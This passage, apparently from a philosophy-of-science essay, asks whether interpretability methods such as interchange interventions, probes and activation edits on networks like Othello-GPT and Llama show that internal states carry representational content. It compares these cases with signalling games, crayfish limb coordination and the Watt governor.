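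Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings to test whether this happens in practice. They compared unrotated units, rotations and reversible neural networks, which can bend activation space as well as rotate it. On the pair-matching task, the score for rotations fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher who used only rotations would have concluded that the variables were easiest to find early in the network. The reversible networks, however, scored almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex mapping scored over 80% even on a network that still had random weights.

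Their other task was to complete sentences. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. Yet with reversible networks, the algorithm scored 100% on models of every size before they had any training. The largest model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer reversible network the algorithm scored nearly 100% throughout training.

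A model with random weights hasn't learned to work out who received the mango, so much of its fit to the algorithm must come from the mapping. Geiger and colleagues are partly reassured by how hard such mappings are to find, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of only one of the algorithms, which stores the first object of the pair-matching task and scored around 50% with every kind of mapping.

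### Which mappings to allow

The simplest remedy is to restrict the mapping to rotations or other linear functions. This is partly justified because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations below, so it can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. The restriction would also exclude the second circuit, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2 shows whether they are equal. In the Pythia experiments, the scores for linear mappings rose roughly as the largest model got better at the task, and came close to 100% only once that model was fully trained.

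Networks don't have to store everything linearly. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols developed "onion" representations, in which a direction stores the symbol's identity and the distance along that direction stores its position in the sequence. A linear mapping can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but one reason may be that most researchers have looked only for linear ones. *Causal Abstraction* doesn't build linearity into the theory, because doing so might rule out meaningful structures, and it treats the choice of variables as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linearity in the Pythia case but admit that they can't justify this formally. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even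 linear mappings may partly learn the task themselves.

Another remedy is to decide, independently of any mapping, which states have content, and allow only mappings that respect those contents. Shea's theory could do this for the clearest cases. A Pythia model with random weights has not been trained, so its states would have no content. D1 would have no content either, because its correlation with the first pair does not contribute to the circuit's success. A theory that bases content only on causal role can't help in this way, because we need a mapping before we can say which variables play which roles.

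Even Shea's theory may not settle which algorithm a trained network implements. Training rewards correct outputs, and every algorithm in Sutter and colleagues' theorem gives correct outputs. To choose between them, Shea would have to say which directions or regions of activation space are the vehicles, which is what the mapping was meant to identify. Geiger and colleagues add that adopting this remedy means no longer explaining implementation in purely interventionist terms. They find nothing wrong with using the complicated mappings for control, since an experimenter can use any of them to work out exactly how to produce the effects that the algorithm predicts.

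They therefore accept that networks implement all these algorithms, but hold that some true claims of this kind explain little. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simpler example of a true claim that explains little. It defines an interpretation of part of a network as an abstraction of that part, so every such part is an interpretation of itself.

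Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a mapping by whether it generalises to new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible network on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its score was low, as we would expect if the mapping had memorised facts about particular names. However, the high scores on random networks also came from inputs that the mapping had not seen during training, though these were similar to the training data. Whether a mapping passes therefore depends on how different the new inputs are, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

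### Causal role and untested inputs

Geiger and colleagues think that abstraction under translation is all we need if we want to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time. But we usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it would do in other cases, or after further training. We may not even have a complete definition of the task. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces correctly because she follows the three-gate algorithm, and she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, then she should also be able to judge pairs of arrows.

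A variation on the hand-written network shows why the algorithm alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we change the last two output weights from −0.99 to 0, so that y is |d1 − d2|. For inputs of 0 and 1, the new network gives the same answers as the old one, and the circuit is a constructive abstraction of both, with the same groups of units. But the networks can disagree if the inputs can be shades of grey between 0 and 1. In (0.5, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the right answer is "same relation". The original network gets this right, because 0.5 − 0.495 − 0.99 is negative and so y is 0. The altered network gets it wrong, with y = 0.5. We could not have learned from the 16 original inputs, or from any interchange interventions on them, that the circuit would be a good guide to the original network but not to the altered one.

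The original network, too, fails if one difference is more than 199 times the other, as with (0.501, 0.5, 1, 0), where y is about 0.008. Someone who explains its behaviour by saying it "represents whether each pair matches" would not expect this error.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that causal role alone is not enough to predict unseen behaviour. We have established that role only for the inputs and interventions we have tested or reasoned about. If an artificial mapping picks out the vehicles, we have no reason to expect new inputs to produce the right values in them. If the vehicles are "native" to how the system works, as Geiger and colleagues put it, the system may well process new inputs in the same way. There is some evidence that variables found with linear mappings help to predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. To judge which vehicles are native, we need to know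 how the system learns as well as what it currently does.

Content could then help us to choose between causal models. Suppose that two units have so far compared only faces. Their causal role in these cases fits the content "these faces have the same expression", but also the more general "these two things are the same". The more general content leads us to expect that the units will also compare arrows. This is a causal hypothesis, on which matching arrows will produce equal activations in the two units, and these will affect the output as they did for faces. An experimenter could state and test it without mentioning content, so content suggests which causal model to try but doesn't supply a further cause. Richmond takes a similar view of computational explanations in cognitive science in *How Computation Explains* (2022). He argues that they help scientists build clear models of the causal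 structures they are looking for, and that we don't need a metaphysics of computation to understand how.

Misrepresentation is harder to fit into this picture. Geiger and colleagues' network treats one pair of different inputs as the same. We can describe a second circuit that includes this exception, and this circuit will be a perfect abstraction of the network. If we use it to assign contents, the network's state represents "the same, or this particular pair", so the network has made no internal mistake. This is the disjunction problem again. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the less accurate causal model.

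Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for preferring the simpler circuit. It may lead to better predictions elsewhere, which would again make content a guide for the investigator. Or some larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and correct it. For instance, if engineers keep training the network with the right labels, the exception will probably disappear, and the simpler circuit will describe the network that results. In that case, whether the answer is an error doesn't depend on the investigator's convenience. But it depends partly on the training process, and we can describe it causally once we include that process in the model.

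Training may also give us a reason beyond convenience to favour simple algorithms. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, and that some networks gradually replace memorised answers with general methods. If so, a simple algorithm is a good guess about how a trained network works. We would not have this reason to trust a simple algorithm that we had matched to a network with random weights.

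## What interventions on trained networks have shown

If content is a useful guide to choosing between causal models, it should help us make correct predictions about trained networks. In many experiments, researchers have interpreted an internal state, changed it and watched the output. Almost all of their results can be restated as claims about a causal mediator. To find out what the interpretation added, we have to ask what this restatement leaves out and whether the interpretation let researchers predict anything they could not have predicted by treating the state as an unlabelled mediator.

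### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known case is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. Each game was only a list of tiles, such as E3 or C4, and the training data included neither the rules nor any description of the board, such as which tiles are adjacent. After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

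They then trained probes to read the colour of each tile from the activations. Their best probe, a small two-layer network, got about 1.7% of tiles wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers ran it on part of a game, chose a tile and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour there. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restore the original board from the list of moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. A researcher who can read the board from one layer may still have to change several layers to control it.

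Li and colleagues compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed ten moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

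Stated without mentioning content, the finding is that certain changes to the activations make some tokens more probable and others less probable. Calling such a change "E6 is now black" lets anyone who knows Othello work out which tokens these will be, even on boards that never occur in training. The label therefore improves prediction, and the experiment could have shown those predictions to be wrong. But a programmer could write the rules of Othello as a function of 64 three-valued variables, without saying that the variables describe discs, and the function would make the same predictions. The label helped the researchers find that function quickly.

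Representational content adds more to the explanation when we ask about mistakes. After an edit, the network's internal board misrepresents the game in the transcript, and the network predicts moves that would be legal on that false board. To call those moves illegal, we have to compare them with the real board, which isn't among the activations. A further test would be to collect illegal moves that the network predicts without an edit and check whether they would have been legal on the board that a probe decodes from its activations.

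### "Black" or "mine"

Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles, and they concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black. In one late layer, this raised the probes' accuracy from 74.8% to 99.6%.

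They could then edit the board by adding a fixed vector to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

If we know whose turn it is, "this disc is black" and "this disc is mine" carry the same information, so mutual information can't be used to choose between them. But the two interpretations lead us to expect different results from interventions. If a direction means "mine", the same push along it should make the network treat a disc as the current player's own, whoever is about to move. A direction for "black" would have to be pushed one way on Black's turns and the other way on White's to have that effect. A better guess about content led researchers to a simpler causal structure that was already in the network. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple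 Transformers* (2023), the new probes succeed even on a one-layer Othello-GPT.

The board representation does not explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in a layer before the first one where they could read the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on. They suggest that simpler rules work late in the game, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in end games, with only 0.112 errors on average. The network therefore seems to reach its predictions by more than one route, and the board representation explains only one of them.

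### Two games in one network

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. But reading a board with a probe is a fairly weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. The two did similarly well on next moves and on probes, but stricter tests, based on a complete description of the game's states and the moves between them, showed that the network trained on random games had recovered more of the game's structure.

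In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once, standard Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip. The same moves are legal in both games on any given board, but in NoMidFlip only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games and lead to different boards.

The network mostly used the same vectors for both games. Vectors from probes for one game edited the other game's board almost as well as that game's own vectors did. A small pathway in the fourth and fifth layers determined which game's rules the network applied. Chawla and colleagues used openings that were legal in both games and measured the probability the network assigned to next moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal only in standard Othello received 0.48 of this probability. Pushing the pathway one way raised the share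 to 0.68, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 0.01. As a control, the researchers pushed the fifth-layer component with the next-largest effect on the distinction between the games, along a direction learned for it in the same way, and the share did not change.

One could describe the pathway simply as a switch between two sets of moves. Saying that it represents which game is in progress gives a more specific prediction, that damaging it should cause moves that belong to the wrong game rather than illegal moves in general. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the pathway, the probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. Measuring only overall accuracy could have missed this error. A causal model with a variable for the switch would also predict the error if it included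 both sets of rules.

A second variant, in which players delete trapped discs, differs so much from standard Othello that almost no training game remains ambiguous after twelve moves. On longer ambiguous games, probes of the fifth layer read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Pushing an earlier layer towards the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%. This fits the idea that training preserves a state only where it helps the network succeed.

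In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) accept that a network may track the state of a board but deny that this amounts to human-like understanding. They present no new experiment. One of their examples is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. Suppose the number is 641 and one domino never falls. We could explain this by saying that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell either, but Gupta and Pruthi think the real explanation is that 641 is prime.

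A record of the dominoes does leave out the fact that 641 is prime. But 641 would be prime, and the domino would stay up, even if nothing in the machine represented primality. The example shows that facts outside a mechanism can help explain what it does, but not that the mechanism's internal states have content. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that Othello-GPT's board states have content and guide its moves, but denies that this alone shows it can learn the structure of new games.

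### What ruling out a lookup table establishes

Yetman argues that critics who liken language models to lookup tables can't be right about all of the models' behaviour, and Othello-GPT is one of his two main examples. Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million games, leaving out the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. When they tested the network on ordinary games, its top choice of move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

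Yetman's other example is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples, each pairing a numerical colour code with a colour name, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were scrambled at random. They then rotated the colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between the colours the same. The model could hardly have memorised these pairs, yet it scored 36%.

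Yetman concludes that representation is the only serious alternative left. He also answers the writer Ted Chiang, who compared language models to a "blurry JPEG" of the web. Yetman says that compressing information may be how a model forms representations, so Chiang's comparison doesn't offer an alternative to them.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that the network stored sequences of moves, but weaker evidence against the idea that it stored boards. Yetman says that the retrained network had never seen many of the possible board positions. Li and colleagues more cautiously claim only that the network hadn't seen the test sequences, and they point out that games with different openings can lead to the same board.

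A network that doesn't use a table could still be using rules of thumb. Yetman himself denies that flexible behaviour is enough to establish representation. He imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road or known that taking every second right turn would get her there. Nanda and colleagues explain the end game similarly. The network may be combining "this tile is empty" with "its neighbours are mine" without working out the whole board.

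On Yetman's definition, even the inputs to such a rule of thumb may be representations, because they carry information that the network uses to behave robustly. His argument therefore supports representation in his sense, but that sense requires only structured causal processing, not states that can be false. The colour experiment showed that the model's answers depended on relations between colours, but nobody identified an internal state responsible for this. For Othello-GPT, the edits to the board provided that kind of evidence.

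### Predicting errors on altered tasks

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether internal interpretations help with prediction. It examines whether states with a known causal role can be used to predict when a language model will be wrong on an altered version of a task. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, with two alterations of each.

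One was a sentence-completion task like the one that Sutter and colleagues used, in which the model has to name the person who received something. The usual causal model has a variable for whether the right answer is the first or the second name. Using distributed alignment search, Huang and colleagues located this variable in the activations with the help of examples that the model got right. Then, for each new sentence, they did the following:

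1. Use an interchange intervention to copy the variable's activations from the new sentence into a run on a sentence that the model is known to handle correctly.
2. Check whether the output is the name that the causal model predicts.
3. Repeat with other known sentences, and trust the model's answer to the new sentence more if the check usually succeeds.

They called this "counterfactual simulation" and compared it with the probability the model gave to its own answer, and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

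| Task and alteration | Llama's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe at end of prompt | Same kind of probe, on the located variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Complete the sentence; names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
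| Recall a fact; different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| Multiple-choice exam; distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Follow an instruction; reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten alterations. It had no such advantage on the original tasks. On the price task, for example, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. Many features correlate with correct answers in familiar cases, but far fewer still do when the task changes. The method's lead was smaller on the exam, perhaps because questions about law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so researchers have only a very incomplete causal model of how Llama answers them.

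Most of this evidence supports causal explanation rather than explanation by content. The probe in the last column used the same located states as counterfactual simulation, but it learned only to tell right answers from wrong ones and assigned the states no content. In every row it did at least as well as the probe at the end of the prompt, which suggests that knowing a state's causal role is useful by itself. It scored lower than counterfactual simulation, but the two methods also use the states differently, so the gap doesn't measure what content adds.

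Still, counterfactual simulation can involve content, depending on where the expected value of the variable comes from. Huang and colleagues allow a researcher to take it from either the new sentence or the model's own answer. If it comes from the sentence, the check tests whether the internal state is right about that sentence. A mismatch is then a reason to expect a wrong answer, and the misrepresentation would explain the error. Taking the value from the model's answer lets the researcher establish only that the answer depended on the variable. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks would help to separate the contribution of content from that of causal role.

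Some states in early layers had large causal effects on the output but were poor predictors of whether the output was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states just as easily when its final answer will be wrong.

### Information that a network does not use

The most common mistake is to name a state after what a probe reads from it. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe for parts of speech may instead be detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated, and that a powerful enough probe can do well by exploiting noise.

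*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a probe that classified statements as true or false. A sparse autoencoder split the probe's direction into features. Some mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour, while others mattered only to the probe. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of probe-only features and 1% for random ones.

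Both sets of features help a probe tell true statements from false ones. If calling them "the model's representation of truth" means anything more than that, removing them should change which statements the model classifies as true. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe mostly did not have this effect, so a researcher would have been wrong to describe those features as the model's representation of truth.

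A state can affect a network's answer even when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. The middle-layer states are causal mediators, but we don't know whether they carry the count in a form the probes missed or only pass on some intermediate signal.

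If a probe succeeds at every layer, its success doesn't show which layers most affect the network's behaviour. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes that used the full activations of Chameleon-7B could tell the tasks apart at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect in layer 5.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

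Interventions avoid these problems but have their own. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns.

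If a fact is stored where tracing effects are strongest, it should be easier to overwrite there. Hase and colleagues tested this with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. In layer 6, where ROME usually makes its edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13). Across all the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

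The tracing result still holds, since restoring those activations restores "Seattle". The idea that the fact is "stored here" added a prediction about a different intervention, and that prediction was wrong. Tracing changes activations during a single run, while ROME changes weights permanently, so the two methods answer different what-if questions. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that resembles tracing more closely. On that task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

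Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that a successful edit may not show where a model represents something. They tested Alpaca-7B on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model has 1,024 attention heads, components that move information between words. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and made the model more truthful by adding a vector to each. Wang and Veitch repeated this and confirmed that it worked much better than editing 16 random heads in the same way.

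The researchers then replaced the simple vectors with the best edits they could find by training. Edits to the selected heads and edits to the random heads now both worked about as well as retraining the same kind of weights throughout the model. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them each worked just as well alone, although none had a high probing accuracy.

Editing the original 16 heads makes the model more truthful, but equally constrained edits elsewhere did at least as much. We would expect them to do less if those 16 heads were where the model represents truth. A trained edit can presumably create a new influence on the output in a part of the network that had no special role before.

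This is less of a problem for Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues took their vectors from probes trained to read the board, not to produce particular moves, so the predicted effect on the moves could have failed to appear. Wang and Veitch, by contrast, trained their edits on truthful and untruthful answers.

### Interventions that succeed for misleading reasons

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how even interchange interventions can mislead when researchers replace only an activation's component along one direction. That direction may combine two parts, one that correlates with the property of interest but doesn't affect the output, and another that would affect the output but normally stays constant.

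Suppose a layer has two units, c and d. Unit c is 1 when a sentence's subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit d is 0 for every normal input, but a value above 0.5 would make the network choose a plural verb. The network gets the subject's number through a path that bypasses both units.

A researcher now tests the diagonal direction, which weights c and d equally. The singular sentence has the activations (−1, 0) and the plural one has (1, 0). Replacing the diagonal part of the first with that of the second gives

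(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Unit d is now 1, so the verb becomes plural. This happens only because the intervention activated a unit that is inactive in normal use. Replacing the values of both units completely would give (1, 0), which has no effect on the verb. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction represents the subject's number and that the network uses it.

In this case, pushing along the diagonal does make the verb plural, but the network doesn't normally produce plural verbs that way. Thinking that it does is a mistake about causes as well as about content, so an investigator who avoided all talk of representation could make it too.

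Interventions often take a network outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes a network's normal activations might form, replacing individual coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the shape. For example, if the normal activations are the points within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags altered activations that lie unusually far from the normal ones. It classes them as harmless if they change the output little and as suspect if they change it a lot.

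A large effect from an unusual activation need not be spurious, though. Li and colleagues edited boards into positions that no game can reach, and the network still predicted the right moves for them. In the example with two units, the researcher predicted only one change, from a singular verb to a plural one, and a dormant unit could easily produce that change by accident. An edit to an Othello board has to produce a set of legal moves, and a different set for each of a thousand boards. Getting all of these right by accident is much harder, so researchers are more likely to discover that they have misread a network when the content they attribute to it implies many detailed predictions.

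## When producing a state and coordinating behaviour with it are separate processes

When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board state, they replaced what the network's earlier layers normally produce, and the later layers went on predicting moves as usual. This suggests that producing an internal state and using it can be separate processes, so that one can fail while the other works. Representational explanations seem well suited to such cases because they distinguish errors in the state from errors in how the network uses it.

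A generating process produces an internal state or activity, and a coordinating process uses it to fit other activity or behaviour to something. In the warehouse robot, the camera and the wheel counter generate the state L, and the later layers use L to fit the robot's movements to its position. Two processes are separable when someone could change or remove either one without affecting how the other works. For instance, covering the camera doesn't change how the later layers subtract L from G, and disconnecting the motors doesn't stop L from matching the robot's square if someone pushes the robot around in daylight.

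### Senders, receivers and users

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game in which a sender observes the condition of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who observes only the signal, chooses an act, and both players do well if the act suits the condition. With two possible conditions, two signals and two acts, the sender and receiver each have four possible rules, which makes 16 combinations. Only two of these succeed every time, and they use the signals in opposite ways. A signal's meaning therefore depends on both the sender's rule and the receiver's rule.

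Brian Skyrms later showed that evolution and simple trial-and-error learning can produce successful signalling even if neither player understands it. This made it easier to apply the model inside an organism, as Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ronald Planer have done. A generating process then acts as the sender and a coordinating process as the receiver.

Rosa Cao also emphasises the process that uses a state. In the slides for the talk *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) distinguishes patterns of neural activity that vary with something from states that have a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. A generating process alone gives us only a pattern of the first kind. Cao adds that not all useful biological processes involve representations, so having a user must mean more than having useful effects.

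### One state, two readers

Suppose a vehicle has to turn towards a lamp, which is on its left or its right equally often. Let x be +1 if the lamp is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. Light sensors set the activation s of a single unit, and normally s = x. We can call the part of the vehicle that uses s the reader. The vehicle turns right if the reader's output is positive and left if it is negative.

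There are two interchangeable readers. One follows the state and outputs s, and the other inverts it and outputs −s. Someone could also reverse the generator by swapping the sensors' wires, or jam it so that s is always +1.

| Generator | Following reader | Inverting reader |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (s = x) | No errors | Always turns away from the lamp |
| Reversed (s = −x) | Always turns away from the lamp | No errors |
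| Jammed (s = +1) | Wrong when the lamp is on the left | Wrong when the lamp is on the right |

The normal and reversed generators both put one bit of information about the lamp into s, so mutual information can't distinguish them. Behaviour alone can't always distinguish them either. If g is +1 for the normal generator and −1 for the reversed one, and r is +1 for the following reader and −1 for the inverting one, the output is r × g × x. The vehicle turns the right way whenever r × g = 1, so a vehicle that never makes a mistake may have two normal parts or two altered ones. To find out which, we have to measure s or replace a part.

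Theories of content disagree about the vehicle with two altered parts. In Lewis's game, it would be a signalling system in which +1 means "lamp on the left". On a historical theory like Shea's, +1 means "left" if engineers trained the vehicle with the sensors already reversed, but presumably still means "right" if someone altered both parts after training. In the second case, the state is false and the reader misuses it on every trial, and the two mistakes cancel out.

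### The substitution test

We can test whether a reader depends on one particular generator by replacing the generator. Suppose a technician replaces the vehicle's light sensors with heat sensors, which also detect the lamp. The test is whether the old reader still succeeds when the new generator carries the same information into the same state.

"The same information" must mean the same values in the same conditions, because the reversed generator also supplies one bit and the following reader always fails with it. When the heat sensors make s equal x, the vehicle passes the test if it still turns towards the lamp. If it doesn't, the reader must have been relying on something else, such as how quickly the light sensors responded or a second wire from them that bypassed s.

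In terms of probabilities, the old reader passes if

P(action | s, generator) = P(action | s)

for the generators we try. Once we know s, learning which generator produced it tells us nothing more about what the vehicle will do. To show that the processes are separable in both directions, we also have to keep the generator, change the reader, and check that s still matches the lamp. Interchange interventions perform only part of this test, because the same network generates the state they supply.

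### How crayfish limbs keep time

The two processes are physically separate in crayfish. A crayfish has four pairs of small limbs, called swimmerets, under its abdomen. Each limb alternates between a power stroke, which pushes the animal forward, and a return stroke. According to *Encoding of Coordinating Information in a Network of Coupled Oscillators* (Schneider, 2017), the rearmost pair starts each cycle, and each of the other pairs follows the pair behind it by about a quarter of a cycle. This fraction stays the same at different speeds, so the delay grows from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds when the cycle lengthens from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. A fixed delay between pairs would therefore not be enough to keep the limbs coordinated as the speed changes.

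Each swimmeret has its own rhythm-generating circuit in one half of a ganglion, the cluster of nerve cells in that segment. *A separate local pattern-generating circuit controls the movements of each swimmeret* (1993) reports that isolated ganglia still produced the normal alternation between power and return strokes after experimenters interrupted all the connections between segments. When the experimenters cut a ganglion down the middle, each half could still produce this alternation by itself.

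They also used a toxin to block nerve impulses and a natural signalling chemical to start slower electrical oscillations in the cells. Cells in the same half of a ganglion kept their normal relative timing, but the two halves were no longer coordinated. Generating the rhythm therefore doesn't require nerve impulses, but coordinating it across circuits does.

Three neurons in each half-ganglion coordinate its activity with that of other segments. *Profiling neurotransmitters in a crustacean neural circuit for locomotion* (Schneider, Seichter and colleagues, 2018) describes them as necessary and sufficient for the quarter-cycle delay. One sends information forward, in bursts of impulses, about the timing, duration and strength of each power stroke. Another sends similar bursts backward about the return stroke. The third receives bursts from other segments and passes their effects on to its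 own limb's circuit.

Mulloney, Hall and Tschuluun (2001), in *Limb Movements during Locomotion*, tested this pathway. They first silenced one ganglion chemically, including the coordinating neurons that start there. The ganglia on either side kept their normal difference in timing, because coordinating fibres from other segments run past the silenced ganglion. They then destroyed the tracts containing these fibres, and found that the tracts were necessary, and usually sufficient, for coordination across the silenced ganglion. Together with the experiments on isolated ganglia, these results show that limb circuits can lose their common timing without losing their rhythms. Silencing the ganglion also showed that one generator can stop while the rest of the system stays coordinated.

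The crayfish might not pass a strict substitution test, however. When a limb's strokes spontaneously vary in strength, the number of impulses in its coordinating bursts varies with them. But when experimenters used a drug to make the whole system more excited, the strokes became stronger without a matching increase in impulses. Schneider's explanation is that the sending and receiving neurons adjust together. If so, the same number of impulses would go with a weak stroke at low excitation and a strong one at high excitation, and a receiver in a calm segment could misread a burst from an excited one. In earlier experiments, giving the front and rear halves of the nerve cord different drug levels changed the timing between them. This fits Schneider's explanation, but the drug also changes how fast the circuits run, which alone might explain the result.

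It is also unclear whether the bursts are about the command to the limb or the limb's movement. The coordinating neurons get the same input from the limb's circuit as the motor neurons do, so their bursts look like copies of the command. But in *Proprioceptive feedback modulates coordinating information in a system of segmentally distributed microcircuits* (2014), Mulloney, Smarandache-Wellmann and colleagues left one swimmeret attached to an otherwise isolated nervous system and moved it themselves. They found that feedback from the limb affected the coordinating signals. Physiologists describe these neurons as encoding and decoding information, yet they could establish what happens when the pathway is cut without deciding whether the bursts are about the command or the movement.

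### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a system can coordinate its behaviour with something without representing it. His example was the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

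At a steady speed, the angle θ between an arm and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6. While the speed is changing, the arms take time to catch up, and the formula no longer holds.

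Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. Watt's device has no such sequence, because the speed and the arms affect each other at the same time. He concluded that the arms' angle and the speed are too closely and continuously related for the angle to represent the speed. William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and this is why the valve lets in the right amount of steam.

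The governor's parts are easier to separate, by the definition used here, than van Gelder's argument suggests. If an engineer unhooks the arms from the valve, they still rise and fall with the engine's speed and could serve as a speedometer. If the engineer instead replaces the arms with an electric speedometer and a motor that moves the linkage to the same positions, the valve should work as before. The two processes are inseparable only in that they form a loop while the engine is running, which is also true of a robot that steers by its own position. So either Bechtel is right that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, or separability isn't enough for representation.

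### States that are not tied to one behaviour

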